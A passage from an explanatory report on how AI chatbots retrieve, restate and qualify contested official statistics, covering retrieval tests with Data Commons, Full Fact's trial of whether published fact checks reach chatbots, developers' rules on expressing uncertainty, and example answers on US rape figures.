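| Model's own number was correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both were wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Fetching numbers from Data Commons helped a lot, but about four in ten of the fetched numbers were still wrong. Usually Data Commons had returned a related statistic, often because it lacked the one requested. Anyone who quoted such a number would be using a weakly sourced figure.

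In the second method, software fetched whole tables and gave them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to use in its answer. About 99% of the statistics in those answers were accurate, but the markers compared them with the fetched tables, so this figure shows how accurately the model copied and doesn't show whether it had the right table. Only 72% to 76% of the conclusions it drew were accurate, and some went beyond the data, such as taking a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals.

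Only 24% to 29% of the 101 test questions got an answer with statistics from Data Commons. People involved in the project did most of the marking. Newer models probably write better queries, but they can't fetch data that Data Commons doesn't have.

Google has since opened Data Commons to AI agents generally. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, dates the first version to September 2025. Users had to run it on their own computers until February 2026, when Data Commons (2026) announced a free hosted service. According to Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, an agent can now search for an indicator, look up its sources and dates, and then fetch the values. Looking up the source first lets a chatbot find out who produced a figure before quoting it. Data Commons still advises users to double-check the results.

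People without such a tool can narrow their request in stages. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) reports the IMF paper's advice to start with the general subject, then choose a dataset, and only then ask for the numbers.

### Which official figure?

A database offers some protection against zombie statistics. Nobody has ever found a table of data behind the 70% poverty figure, so a chatbot that took its numbers only from official databases would find the World Bank's household data or nothing. But a good figure may exist even when the chatbot finds nothing. In Google's test of the first method, Data Commons lacked the relevant dataset for 30% to 37% of the models' questions.

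Contested statistics are harder, because the database may hold several correct answers. In an example from Tebrake (2025), *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, a chatbot put a government's debt at 117.1% of GDP. The official figures were 123.3% for gross debt, which is everything the government owes, and 97.6% for net debt, which subtracts some of its financial assets. Querying the database would have prevented the error, but someone would still have had to choose between gross and net debt.

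Software can choose which indicator to use without anyone noticing. Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn in Data Stewards' *Research radar StatGPT and the fourth wave of open data* that when datasets are poorly described, a system may treat "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to find.

The choice matters much more for sexual violence. A tool asked for the number of rapes in the United States in a year could return any of three official figures: 804,180 incidents from the Justice Department's crime survey, 1,362,000 female victims from the CDC's survey, or the FBI's count of rapes known to the police. Returning only the first match would in effect favor one side of the dispute, and the exact number and government link would make the answer look beyond question.

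StatGPT prompts users to specify which dataset they mean, which is a better approach. It works only if each option includes a description of what the survey counts, since a legislator's aide may never have heard of either survey. The simplest solution may be to return both estimates, each with a one-line definition.

### Do published corrections reach chatbots?

Fact-checkers hope chatbots will find their articles and change their answers. In its 2026 trial, Full Fact tested whether they do. Its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 just before publishing the fact check, and again once it was online.

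Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself. When asked about a fake image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model answered correctly, drawing on Full Fact's article, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said it was real. Grok dropped an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

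The fall from 33 errors to six does not measure the effect of the fact checks, because Full Fact didn't say how many answers it collected in each round, and a model may answer differently the second time anyway. The cases where a model cited the article are better evidence. To measure the effect properly, Full Fact could ask about some claims twice before publishing anything on them.

OpenAI told Full Fact that its tests didn't reflect the usual ChatGPT experience because they used a connection meant for developers. OpenAI also said that giving the models links to social media posts, instead of the pictures and videos themselves, had affected the results. Google's objection, described earlier, was to the connection and the age of the models. Full Fact replied that it had sampled several versions because it can't tell which ones people are using in apps.

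These are fair objections to using the trial to estimate how often ordinary users see such errors. Google's successful retest on the Gemini website is less reassuring than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when many of the fact checks were already online.

Old statistics are probably harder to correct than new fake images. A fact check may be one of only a few pages about an image that appeared yesterday, whereas PolitiFact's article on the 70% figure has competed with decades of copies since 2014. The organisations that published the figure could do more than a fact-checker can. If UNDP corrected the sentence in the online edition of its 1995 report, a chatbot that opened the report would find the correction. A note at the top might not be enough, because warnings had little effect in Slocum's training experiment when the text below them stayed the same.

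### Should statistical offices check what chatbots do with their figures?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argued in July 2026 that statistical offices should monitor the "last mile", where chatbots and other services restate official figures for the public. A restated figure can lose its reference period, its revision note or the name of the agency that produced it. The OECD concludes that the quality of a statistic now depends on every step between its production and the public, as well as on the original data.

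The OECD suggests that language models may keep repeating official statistics that are out of date. Its best evidence is a 2025 study by Mike Thelwall and colleagues, in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The OECD's claim is plausible, but the study did not test outdated statistics, and a chatbot with a search tool might do better.

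A statistics office such as ONS could start cheaply by asking the main chatbots every month how many women in England and Wales are killed by a partner or former partner. Staff would record whether each answer gave the current figure, stated its year and specified that the killers were partners or former partners. This would catch outdated figures, such as two women a week, and figures given without their definition.

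Monitoring alone would not change any answers, so an office would also have to improve its own pages or persuade developers to act. It would have little reason to look for figures it never published, such as the claim that women own 1% of the world's property, which nobody is responsible for.

### What do developers and governments ask of models?

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" as one way to reduce the harm from mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified what models should do about false or unsupported premises. This would apply when a user asks why 70% of the world's poor are women.

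*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rule on uncertainty as a guideline in the February 2025 version, in which the rules against lying and factual errors ranked higher. Guidelines come last in OpenAI's order of authority, after users' instructions. A user who wants a speech without qualifications could therefore override the rule on uncertainty more easily than the one on accuracy.

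In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be as confident as the evidence warrants. President Trump set a similar requirement in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a truth-seeking standard, which includes admitting uncertainty when reliable information is missing or conflicting. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to put the requirement into their contracts.

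All three ask for roughly the same thing, but a contract has more force than a developer's own document. OpenAI describes its rules as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". A user has no way to enforce that target if ChatGPT states a contested figure too firmly, while a federal agency could at least complain to its supplier.

Developers and outsiders can test whether models follow their developers' rules, but only after someone has turned the general wording into specific requirements. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules. For contested statistics, a tester would need a list of figures and a pass mark, such as explaining what a figure measures in at least 90% of answers.

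The list would also have to be long. A model that gives this explanation only 80% of the time would have about a one in five chance of reaching the 90% mark on a test of 20 figures, but a chance of under 1% on a test of 100.

A government that runs such a test has a further problem, because it publishes some of the disputed figures itself. CDC's web page on defensive gun use has included the range of 60,000 to 2.5 million at some times and omitted it at others. If an agency had used that page as its answer key, the same answer could have passed one year and failed the next.

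### A weak answer and a good one

Suppose someone asks how many women are raped in the United States each year. A chatbot connected to an official database could give this answer:

> According to the US Justice Department, 804,180 women are raped in the United States each year.

The number is exact and the source is real, but the sentence is wrong, because the crime survey counted incidents, not women, and not only rapes. A better answer would be:

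> The CDC estimates that about 1.4 million women, or 1.1%, experience rape or attempted rape in a year. The Justice Department's crime survey found about 804,000 rapes and sexual assaults in 2025, but that figure counts incidents, including those with male victims. The surveys use different questions, and only 16.5% of the people the CDC invited took part, so the true number could be higher or lower than the CDC's estimate. Even the crime survey finds hundreds of thousands of victims of rape or sexual assault a year.

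This answer gives the user a number to start from and explains why someone else might quote a different one. It leaves out a lot, including telescoping and the crime survey's new questionnaire, but the user can ask about those.

### Can a chatbot express too much doubt?

The better answer is also about five times as long, and many users don't want that. OpenAI reported that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. In Google's 2024 test, people usually preferred the answers with figures from Data Commons. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought this might be partly because those answers contained more statistics. A developer who simply followed users' preferences could produce a chatbot that gives more statistics and explains fewer of them.

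Much of the useful information takes very few words, though. A speechwriter could use this sentence:

> CDC estimates that about 1.4 million American women a year experience rape or attempted rape.

It is slightly shorter than the weak answer, but it names the source and describes what the survey measured. An opponent could still cite the lower figure from the crime survey, so the speechwriter would need to know the longer answer too.

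A more serious objection is that people can use doubt to dismiss real harm. Someone who wanted to play down rape could quote "the true number could be higher or lower" and claim that nobody knows whether it is common. Research on official statistics mostly finds that giving a range does not reduce trust, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because readers might trust the chatbot as much as before and still worry less about rape.

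The best protection against misuse is to say exactly what is in doubt. Readers could take "estimates vary widely" to mean that the problem might not exist. An answer that ends with the lower survey's estimate of hundreds of thousands of victims is much harder to misuse, because it makes clear that the doubt is about the size of the problem.

Chatbots also need to apply the same standard to figures that suit different sides. If a chatbot warns that surveys may exaggerate defensive gun use but gives the crime survey's estimate of 60,000 without comment, gun owners would have good reason to think it is biased. The same goes for a chatbot that questions the CDC's rape estimate but accepts the Justice Department's.
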